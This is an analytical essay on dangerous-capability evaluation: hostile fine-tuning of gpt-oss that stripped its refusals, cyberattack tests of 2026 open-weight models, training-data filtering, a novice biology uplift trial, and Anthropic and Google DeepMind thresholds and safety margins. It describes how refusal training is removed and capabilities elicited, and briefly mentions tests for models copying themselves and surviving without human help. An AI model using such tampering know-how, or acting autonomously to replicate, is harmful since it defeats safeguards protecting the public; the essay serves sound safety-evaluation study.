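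The researchers fine-tuned the model in two areas, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers AI self-improvement, but they judged the model too far from that threshold for fine-tuning to close the gap. One kind of training rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little or no loss of general ability. The other kind aimed to make the model more skilled in each area. For biology, the researchers trained it to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a prepared system to find a hidden string.

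They mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. In biology, they also compared gpt-oss with three leading open-weight models of mid-2025: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The version for release | Much better on several tests | Slightly better, within the margin of error |
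| o3 | One point ahead on one in-house test and behind on the rest; about level on outside tests | Level or behind |
| Open-weight models of mid-2025 | Level or somewhat ahead on most tests | Not compared |

Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it declined to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. The training had removed a mask, like taking the packing off a fragile glass. The fine-tuned model was still much worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that skill.

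Removing refusals could not reveal hidden cybersecurity ability, because gpt-oss had never refused the test tasks. Specialist training barely helped either. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints in any of five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together. Most of the failures occurred because the model mismanaged its time, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that have little to do with hacking.

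The researchers also extrapolated from the success rates they had measured, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker privately searching public code for flaws. Needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker from targeting a live system, where every failed attempt risks discovery.

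OpenAI released the model. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision, but that they did not aim to make a final judgement of the model's risk themselves.

### How strong the evidence was

The study's main strength is that it tested something close to what a determined attacker would have. It also gave a rough figure for the attacker's budget, but "seven figures" could mean $1 million or $9 million. The paper does not report how performance rose with spending, information that would have helped readers considering a different budget.

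The researchers give several reasons why a real attacker might do better. Their specialist datasets were fairly small, and they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, and an attacker might train the model further on material that OpenAI had filtered out. Casper and colleagues criticize such tests more broadly for concentrating on fine-tuning when people can alter a model in many other ways. A safeguard that holds against one kind of tampering can fail against another, and nobody yet knows which attacks an evaluator has to try.

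The comparison with o3 is also less reassuring in biology than it sounds. OpenAI rates a model High in that area if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The study used only question sets, most of them harmless substitutes for the dangerous task, and involved no novices. The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended on the earlier judgement that o3 was below High. By then OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so o3 may not have been far below the threshold.

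### Two claims with different lifetimes

The study supports two claims. One is absolute: even after hostile fine-tuning, gpt-oss is below the High threshold. The other is marginal: its release adds little to what people could already do with other models. A little notation shows how they differ. For a dangerous task *T*, let

*c* = the lowest cost of getting a system that can do *T*, starting from gpt-oss

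*c*₀ = the lowest cost of getting one without gpt-oss, from anything else available

The absolute claim is that *c* is greater than X, and the marginal claim is that *c* is not much less than *c*₀. Both costs fall over time, which affects the two claims differently. In the following invented example, X is $5 million.

| | At release | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, starting from the model | $20 million | $2.5 million |
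| *c*₀, without the model | $22 million | $100,000 |
| Is the model below the threshold? | Yes | No |
| Does the model add little? | Yes | Yes |

Better methods can now push gpt-oss past the threshold, so the absolute claim that it stays below is false. The marginal claim, that its release adds little to what other open models already allow, is now stronger because a newer open model offers a much cheaper route. There is therefore no reason to regret this release, but anyone with $100,000 can now do what the threshold was meant to prevent.

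Wallace and colleagues saw this problem and warned that a series of releases could push open models to the High or Critical level without any clear jump. Suppose each new model scores three points more than the best one already public. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best public score is 30 points higher. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, as gpt-oss did.

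The claim that gpt-oss added little beyond existing open-weight models also had better support in biology than in cybersecurity. The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology. They did not fine-tune those models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the claim more credible. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the claim had to rest mainly on gpt-oss's weak absolute performance.

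### The open-weight models of 2026

Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity, but they expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Open models have since advanced quickly. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 narrow hacking tasks and found it comparable to the best models released four months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

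CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The gap varies with the model and the tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a larger gap on CAISI's overall measure.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its results on simulated networks can be roughly compared with those in the gpt-oss study, though the networks were different. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone directed it to and gave it initial access. In a separate set of 41 tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit, whereas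 leading US models did so in 20. Moonshot then published the weights, according to TechInformed.

By October, GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular. This was the firm's best result for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). The general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss in 2025 no longer stop the best open models from completing some attacks.

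There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests in which SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 to be a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks. The model refused none of the hazardous tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to remove any refusals.

The absolute claim about gpt-oss is therefore uncertain and not very important. Attackers now have better training methods and better models to learn from, so the cost of making gpt-oss dangerous has probably fallen since 2025. But a group with several million dollars would be foolish to spend it on gpt-oss when it could start from Kimi K3. The marginal claim has held up for the same reason, though it doesn't show that the newer models are safe.

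Their size gives the newest models some protection against modification. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, over twenty times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Someone with a fixed budget can therefore modify a very large model less. This protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper, and it doesn't apply to people who can use a modified copy hosted by someone else.

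Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, recommend judging an open model by the most capability a well-resourced actor could get from it through fine-tuning. They also want developers to act at a lower level of measured capability than they would for a closed model. But their framework shares a weakness with the marginal claim because it allows lighter testing for models well below the closed-source frontier. As that frontier rises, a model could qualify for lighter testing while being more dangerous than any model of 2025. The framework's fixed "red lines" guard against this only if the lighter tests can detect when a model crosses one.

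They recommend releasing models in stages, and give GLM-5.3 as an example. Security partners tested it first. Z.ai then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release lets a developer discover unexpected abilities while it can still withdraw the model, but it doesn't reduce what an attacker can do with the weights once they are published.

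### Making a capability expensive to acquire

A developer could also make modification harder. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, where fine-tuning can expose it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker would have to teach it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological threats from the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

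Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. In one version, a small language model then selected which of those to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

To measure what the models knew, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about biology related to threats but fairly harmless in itself. The standard question set was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

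They then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the protections used for comparison, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

The resistance is impressive compared with earlier defences, but the attacks used to test it were small compared with the budget in the gpt-oss study. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or roughly a hundred dollars at a few dollars per processor-hour. The attacker OpenAI imagined had at least ten thousand times as much to spend. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands, so the researchers don't expect computing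 costs to stop an attacker.

They think good training data may be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions they used had cost their makers over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. An X that counts only computing costs would leave out the cost of data. This is also the least certain part of the argument, because nobody knows how much data an attacker needs, and stronger models may make it cheaper to produce.

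A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search engine can find the passage, a person could find it without the model. Casper and colleagues add that experts search more effectively than novices, so a model ignorant of biology might also be worse at finding what it needs, though they know of no direct test of this in large models.

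The gpt-oss results suggest that removing only part of the dangerous material from training data doesn't work. OpenAI had cut some of the biology material in the model's training data by about half. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, based on a comparison with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole categories of documents, but they trained much smaller models, and it is unclear whether larger ones would piece the knowledge together from the remaining data. Filtering may be even less useful against hacking, because attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as defending it.

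## Biological-weapons thresholds and trials with human novices

OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns what novices could do with a model, but no novices took part in its study of gpt-oss. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons also describe both people and software. The most direct way to test what people can do with a model is to give them a hard task, let only some of them use AI, and compare how many succeed in each group. Researchers have done this in a real laboratory with harmless tasks.

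### The wording of the two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold for existing weapons and a higher threshold for new weapons.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with support from recent PhDs of top programmes |
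| Resources | Not stated | Millions of dollars, for example |
| Task | Make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Design a new agent and carry the work through to deployment |
| What the model contributes | Significant help | The expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Outcome | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Potential for harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
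| Comparison | Not stated | "A world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023" |

Evaluators have to fill the gaps in the lower threshold themselves. A graduate with $5,000 and a graduate with $5 million both have a basic technical background, but a model might make a weapon feasible for only one of them. The policy also doesn't quantify "significantly". In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic explains that it measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could achieve without frontier models, for example with the best models of 2023. That baseline suits the higher threshold, but the lower one concerns people with far fewer resources.

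Help also differs from substitution in that a model can help a little or a lot, while substitution is closer to all or nothing. If a model lets a team do five years' work in one, but the team still needs a specialist for one crucial decision, the model has helped enormously without replacing the specialist.

### A disposition of a person and a model together

Both thresholds depend on a difference between two chances of success:

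*uplift* = *P*(success | person, other resources, model) − *P*(success | person, other resources)

The uplift can change while the model's weights stay the same, because it also depends on the person and the other resources. Philosophers call a disposition extrinsic when it depends partly on things outside the object. For example, a key loses its power to open a certain door if someone changes the lock.

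A model could make the most difference to someone with intermediate skill. An expert may gain little from it because she would have succeeded anyway, and a complete beginner may gain little because he can't tell good advice from bad. A threshold therefore has to specify who is using the model to define the disposition fully.

The alternatives available to the person matter just as much. Suppose a graduate has a 2% chance of completing a task with the AI models of 2023, a 7% chance with the models that competitors sell today, and an 8% chance with a new model. The new model's uplift is six percentage points against the 2023 baseline but one point against today's. Measuring each new model against the current baseline could therefore miss a series of small increases, as could also happen with open-weight releases.

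Fixing the baseline at 2023 prevents this, but that baseline gets harder to reproduce every year. Although evaluators can keep AI tools away from a comparison group, they can't remove what people have already learned from those tools or the AI-written pages that web searches now return.

### What the May 2026 rewording changed

The current wording of the higher threshold dates from 26 May 2026. Under the previous wording, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", with weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19. The new wording instead requires that the model be able to substitute for a scarce specialist, and it assumes a better-funded team. It also lowers the required harm to about the level of Covid-19 and adds the comparison with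 2023.

In the Opus 4.8 system card, published two days later, Anthropic called this a clarification and argued that its earlier reasons for placing models below the threshold still applied. That is plausible for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026. Anthropic had judged it too weak in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses, and those weaknesses would also prevent it from replacing a top specialist. But "clarification" understates the change, which Anthropic describes as a revision in its list of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026).

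The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. He is right that a model can now give experts a great deal of help without crossing the threshold, as long as it doesn't replace them. But the threshold isn't strictly harder to cross, because the new wording covers weapons about as harmful as Covid-19, which the old wording left out, and a richer team can do more with the same model.

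The difference matters for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the higher threshold, but also thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the old definition of crossing it. Anthropic might still have placed Mythos 5 below the old threshold, but only by arguing that the resulting weapons would be no worse than Covid-19.

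A forum post, *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, makes the related complaint that Anthropic changed what it was trying to measure but ran no new tests with human participants for Opus 4.8.

### Knowledge tests and expert red-teaming

Companies test these thresholds in three main ways. Knowledge tests take the least effort, because a computer can run them on every new model. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images. According to Anthropic, experts averaged 22% on it, while Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Mythos Preview 57%. For the higher threshold, Anthropic uses a task that 57 people from the top of the American machine-learning and biology job market had already done. They had two or three hours to study a small set of measurements on RNA sequences, predict how well other sequences would work, and design better ones. Opus 4.8 did better than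 90% of them at prediction but did not reach the top quarter at design.

The RNA data are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised them. Anthropic describes a good result as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences, and designing sequences is only part of making a weapon. Knowledge tests also leave out the person who would use the model. A model may beat virologists on questions that experts wrote in technical language but still be a poor guide for someone who doesn't know what to ask.

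In expert red-teaming, specialists work through parts of a dangerous project with a model and judge how useful it is. Chemists who did this with Mythos Preview found that it was good at pulling together published research, which would save an attacker time, but that it sometimes made careless reasoning errors that would lead to failure. A multiple-choice test would probably not have revealed this combination. However, the result depends on the impressions of a few people. Experts also know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, so they may overestimate how much the model would help a novice.

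Uplift trials measure that help directly. The organisers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers two such trials as well as red-teaming and automated tests. For Opus 4.8, the company ran only the automated tests because it judged the model weaker overall than Mythos Preview.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

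Most earlier public trials asked people to plan an experiment or find information, and the few that involved laboratory work were very small, short or both. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, about four-fifths of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques.

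The participants received four hours of training in how to use language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They could not study or use the assigned tools at home, and the researchers blocked email and messaging to prevent outside help.

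The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. For each task they received a goal and a list of available materials, some irrelevant, but no protocol. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

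The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available after six weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final days. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to this changing set of models, not of any single model.

The researchers' main outcome, chosen before the trial, was completing all three central tasks (cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production). Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

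| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

*P* is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if AI makes no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if *P* is below 0.05. For the main outcome, the 95% confidence interval of the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

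Some results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones. The statistically significant result for cell culture is also uncertain, because it leaves out people who missed sessions and the researchers did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

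After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often named the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, which may help explain why they did not help more. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

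Some participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, so the models couldn't be used to check how their cells looked. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not noticeably more successful at cell culture. The trial can't show how much of the difficulty came from the models and how much from their users.

### How often the trial would miss a doubling

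The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, based on pilot simulations, and about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. So few people succeeded in either group that even a large effect would have been hard to detect.

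A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose that 5% of novices would succeed without AI and 10% with it. Two groups of 76 would then produce about four and eight successes, respectively. The test that Hong and colleagues used gives *P* = 0.18 for this result, which is far from significant. If four people succeeded without AI, twelve would have to succeed with it for the result to be significant. Allowing for chance variation in both groups, a trial of this size would detect the doubling only about one time in five.

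Detecting it four times in five would require roughly 380 people per group, each with eight weeks of laboratory time. Hong and colleagues make a similar calculation from the 6.6% success rate in their internet group. They estimate the statistical power at 36% if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them.

The phrase "no significant difference" is therefore easy to misread. If AI doubled the number of people able to make a biological weapon, most people would call that significant help, but a trial like this would usually miss it. The result is better evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase in novices' success, which would probably have produced a significant difference.

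Trials can gain statistical power by counting intermediate steps, since more people complete those. Hong and colleagues recommend this approach, which gave them their clearest signs of an effect. But Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people who finish and deploy a weapon, so evaluators would still have to estimate how many of those who get further would do both.

### Results that describe older models

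The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which none of the participants had used. That model's time horizon on METR's software tasks was several times that of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial. Progress in software may not carry over to laboratory work, but the models tested in the trial were clearly no longer the best available.

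Some of this delay is unavoidable, because cells take days to grow and the organisers had to recruit participants, run eight weeks of sessions and analyse the data. Meanwhile, companies release new models every few months. A developer can run an automated test before each release because it takes only hours or days, but the test doesn't include the people the threshold is about.

If the models of mid-2025 had clearly helped novices, it would be reasonable to assume that stronger successors would help at least as much. A failure to find an effect doesn't support a similar inference about later models. Uplift from the same model may also increase as people learn to use it better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with software built on top of the models.

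### Whether a trial measures the model or the people

Voudouris and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the outcome of an uplift test depends even more on the people than on the AI system. Sorting participants by skill isn't enough, because team size and the members' personalities, motivation and knowledge of jailbreaks also affect the result. So it is unclear whether the test has measured a property of the AI system or the ability of a human team.

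Random assignment partly addresses this. It makes the groups similar on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the AI. In the laboratory trial, people in the internet group with stronger nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that reasoning ability or previous biology experience changed how much AI helped, though their trial was too small to rule out such an effect.

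Random assignment can't show that another group of people would benefit equally. The participants were mostly students who worked alone and received hourly pay. Anthropic's lower threshold also covers groups, and a real attacker could work at night, ask friends and divide up the work. But the participants had an equipped laboratory, ready supplies and separate tasks that they never had to combine into one project. Some of these differences would make a real attacker's work easier and others would make it harder, and nobody knows which matter more.

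The other reply to Voudouris and colleagues is that the threshold is about people. A perfect measurement of the model alone would not show whether a graduate could use it to make a weapon. Voudouris and colleagues ask evaluators to specify the subject of measurement, and here the subject is a certain kind of person using a certain model. The influence of human traits is therefore part of what the test should measure, not a flaw in it, and participants should resemble the people the threshold describes. Choosing such participants is difficult while the lower threshold does not specify those people's resources.

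A trial of this kind is hardly possible for the higher threshold. It would need dozens of teams, each with several recent PhDs and millions of dollars, working for years. Anthropic therefore relies on expert judgement and on tests of parts of the process.

### Deciding when a capability cannot be ruled out

Anthropic first had to make such a decision about its lower threshold in May 2025, before the laboratory trial began. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming and several knowledge tests. The model advised novices better than its predecessors had. Anthropic did not establish that the model had crossed the threshold, but concluded that it could not rule this out, and released Opus 4 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. These include classifiers that block dangerous requests and stronger protection against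 theft of the weights.

Under the policy then in force, Anthropic could release a model without those safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A developer held to this standard will sometimes restrict a harmless model, but it is less likely to release a dangerous one than a developer that waits for proof of danger.

The laboratory trial would probably not have changed the decision. Participants used several models, including Opus 4 without the classifiers. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the trial couldn't exclude a doubling of novices' success. It therefore can't show that a model is far below a threshold for significant help.

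Since then, Anthropic has largely stopped trying to establish whether its strongest models are below the lower threshold. Instead, it applies the safeguards as if the models had crossed it. It did so with Opus 4.8 in May 2026, with Claude Opus 5 in July and, according to its system card, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Anthropic says it may analyse the threshold in less detail when it already has the necessary safeguards, because less depends on the answer. This is sensible as long as the safeguards work, but the public then learns less about how much help the models could give without safeguards.

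The higher threshold now matters more, and it has become harder to judge whether a model falls below it. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the September conclusion rested mostly on tests carried out by people, and called for new tests and independent assessment.

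In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The company still limits access to vetted organisations because the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity could be used for harm as well as good. Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in capability.

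A simple calculation shows how a jump could happen. Suppose that designing and deploying a new weapon takes six steps, and that a team using the current model has a 90% chance of completing each of five of them. The sixth needs the judgement of a top specialist, and there the chance is 5%. The chance of completing all six is

0.9⁵ × 0.05 ≈ 3%

If the next model raises the chance of success at the sixth step to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall chance becomes 35%, but tests of the other five steps would show no change.

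Evaluators could detect this jump after training by testing the sixth step directly, if they knew which step it was. Anthropic identified the abilities missing from Mythos Preview as open-ended reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. No standard automated test measures these well, so the company would have to repeat the expert sessions with each new model, even models it expects to be no stronger than the last. Even then, it would detect the jump only once the model existed, when anyone who stole the weights could use them.

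## Safety margins and retesting intervals at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A company that learns of a dangerous capability only when a model already has it may have no time left to prepare. The company can instead set a warning threshold well below the dangerous level and act when a model reaches it. The test then only has to stay valid until the next one. Similarly, a car's fuel warning light might come on when there is enough petrol for another 60 kilometres, which is safe as long as the driver passes a petrol station every 40. The gap between the warning threshold and the dangerous level is the safety margin, and it has to be larger than anything the model could gain between tests.

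Anthropic and Google DeepMind both began with numerical rules of this kind but have since dropped the numbers.

### Anthropic's rules of 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The company aimed for a safety margin of 6× in effective compute, a measure of the computing power a model's training was worth. It promised to repeat its tests after every 4× increase, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

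A model counted as dangerous if it already had the capability, or if someone could bring the capability out with post-training techniques that cost less than 1% of the original training cost. For a model that cost $100 million to train, evaluators had to consider what an attacker could do with less than $1 million. Anthropic noted that this was almost certainly enough to remove refusal training.

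Anthropic wrote one of the tests into the policy. A model would count as showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks.

If a model triggered the warning test before the necessary safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test proved oversensitive, the company would write a better one. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would restrict access to the weights, and senior staff would discuss deleting them. When the rules worked as intended, Anthropic would train models that just triggered the test but were still slightly below the dangerous level, and would not train more capable ones until the safeguards were in place.

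### Effective compute

Two models trained with the same computing power can differ greatly in ability because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. Effective compute accounts for these improvements. Anthropic defined it in 2023 as roughly the computing power it would have taken to train a model without them. If a company doubles its computing power and uses a method that is twice as efficient, effective compute quadruples.

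In a later version of the policy, Anthropic defined an increase of *K* in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the old model would have gained from *K* times the training compute. Researchers can estimate *K* by training a series of increasingly large models with the old method and plotting their performance against training compute. The new model's effective compute is the amount of compute at which this curve reaches the new model's performance.

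Developers can track effective compute during training without testing for any dangerous skill. But a model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its ability in a particular field. Two models with the same effective compute could differ in biology because one was trained on more biology text. Anthropic planned to use tasks close to the capabilities its thresholds cover, such as coding and science, and called the choice of method an open research question.

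### When a 6× margin is enough

If a model becomes dangerous at effective compute *D*, a 6× margin means the alarm sounds at *D*/6. In the worst case, a model is tested just below *D*/6, passes, and isn't tested again until its effective compute has grown 4×. By then it has reached about two-thirds of *D*, so the next test sounds the alarm with a margin of 1.5× left.

Now suppose that in the same interval somebody publishes a scaffold that improves the model as much as doubling its training compute would. The model reaches 8/6 of *D*, or 133%, before the next test. In general, a margin *B* is large enough only if

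*B* ≥ *g* × *e* × *u*

where *g* is the growth in effective compute between tests, *e* is the gain from enhancements that people discover after the last test, and *u* is the factor by which that test understated the model because of weak elicitation. If *B* is 6 and *g* is 4, then *e* and *u* together can use up no more than 1.5×.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates how large gains like *e* can be. It converts published results into compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. It covers tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. Most of the techniques gave gains of more than 5×, and some more than 20×. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the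 original training, so an attacker could afford it under Anthropic's 2023 rule.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and a large gain on one benchmark does not imply an equal gain on a dangerous task. Evaluators today would also include most of these techniques in their tests, so only newer ones would count towards *e*. In 2025 Anthropic informally estimated the combined effect of post-training enhancements at 3× a year, which is about 1.3× in three months and 1.7× in six. The table applies both kinds of estimate to a model that barely passed its last test and has since grown 4× in effective compute.

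| Gain from enhancements since the last test | Total growth | Position relative to the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4× | 67% |
| Three months at 3× a year | 5.3× | 88% |
| Six months at 3× a year | 6.9× | 115% |
| One new technique worth 2× | 8× | 133% |
| One new technique worth 5× | 20× | 333% |

An annual average also hides sudden jumps. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is far longer when it can reason in writing. An evaluator in 2023 could hardly have allowed for a gain of that size, because OpenAI did not release its first model trained to reason at length until September 2024.

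### Why Anthropic gave up the fixed margin

Anthropic replaced most of its numbers in October 2024. Anthropic's list of changes in version 3.4 of the policy gives a reason for each.

| | 2023 | October 2024 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests specified in advance | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change often |
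| Elicitation | Techniques costing up to 1% of training | The effort a realistic attacker would make | New research makes specific methods outdated |
| Margin | 6× | Informal forecasts of progress before the next round | Nobody can yet say confidently how large a margin is needed |
| Full retest | After 4× effective compute or three months | After 4× effective compute or six months of enhancements | Three months led teams to test often instead of thoroughly |

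Anthropic called the new kind of argument an affirmative case. The company had to identify the most likely and serious ways someone could misuse the model, and present strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. It also had to show that researchers with an attacker's resources could not elicit those skills from a version without safety training, and forecast how results might improve before the next round of testing. If it could not make the case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it could not make the case for Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons.

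From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case for continuing with its existing safeguards, whereas in 2023 it could continue unless a test produced a warning sign. The newer standard is stricter when the tests are poor.

Anthropic also published a review of how well it had kept to the original rules, and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This meant that *u* in the formula was above 1, which used up part of the margin. In one field, the evaluators had not designed their tests to establish a 6× margin, because they did not know how to predict one with confidence.

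A safety margin of 6× in effective compute is hard to set because evaluators have to know how test scores rise with effective compute and at what point a model becomes dangerous. They can measure the scores on smaller models, but they would need a dangerous model to find the dangerous point directly. Anthropic relied on rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

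The longer interval is harder to defend than the other changes. On Anthropic's own estimate of 3× a year, six months of enhancements combined with 4× growth would exceed the old 6× margin, as the table shows. Anthropic dropped that margin when it lengthened the interval, so it no longer had a number to check the interval against. It measured enhancements in months because it had no way to measure their effect, so six months with a breakthrough would count the same as six months without one. The policy did let a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, order a full assessment at any time.

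### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, used the same idea. Its "early warning evaluations" had a pass mark meant to show that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Google DeepMind aimed to repeat these evaluations after every 6× increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

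Google needed a larger safety margin than Anthropic because its compute interval between tests was longer. If enhancements add 1.3× in three months, a model could grow 7.9× between tests in the worst case. Google promised an adequate margin but did not say how large it would be.

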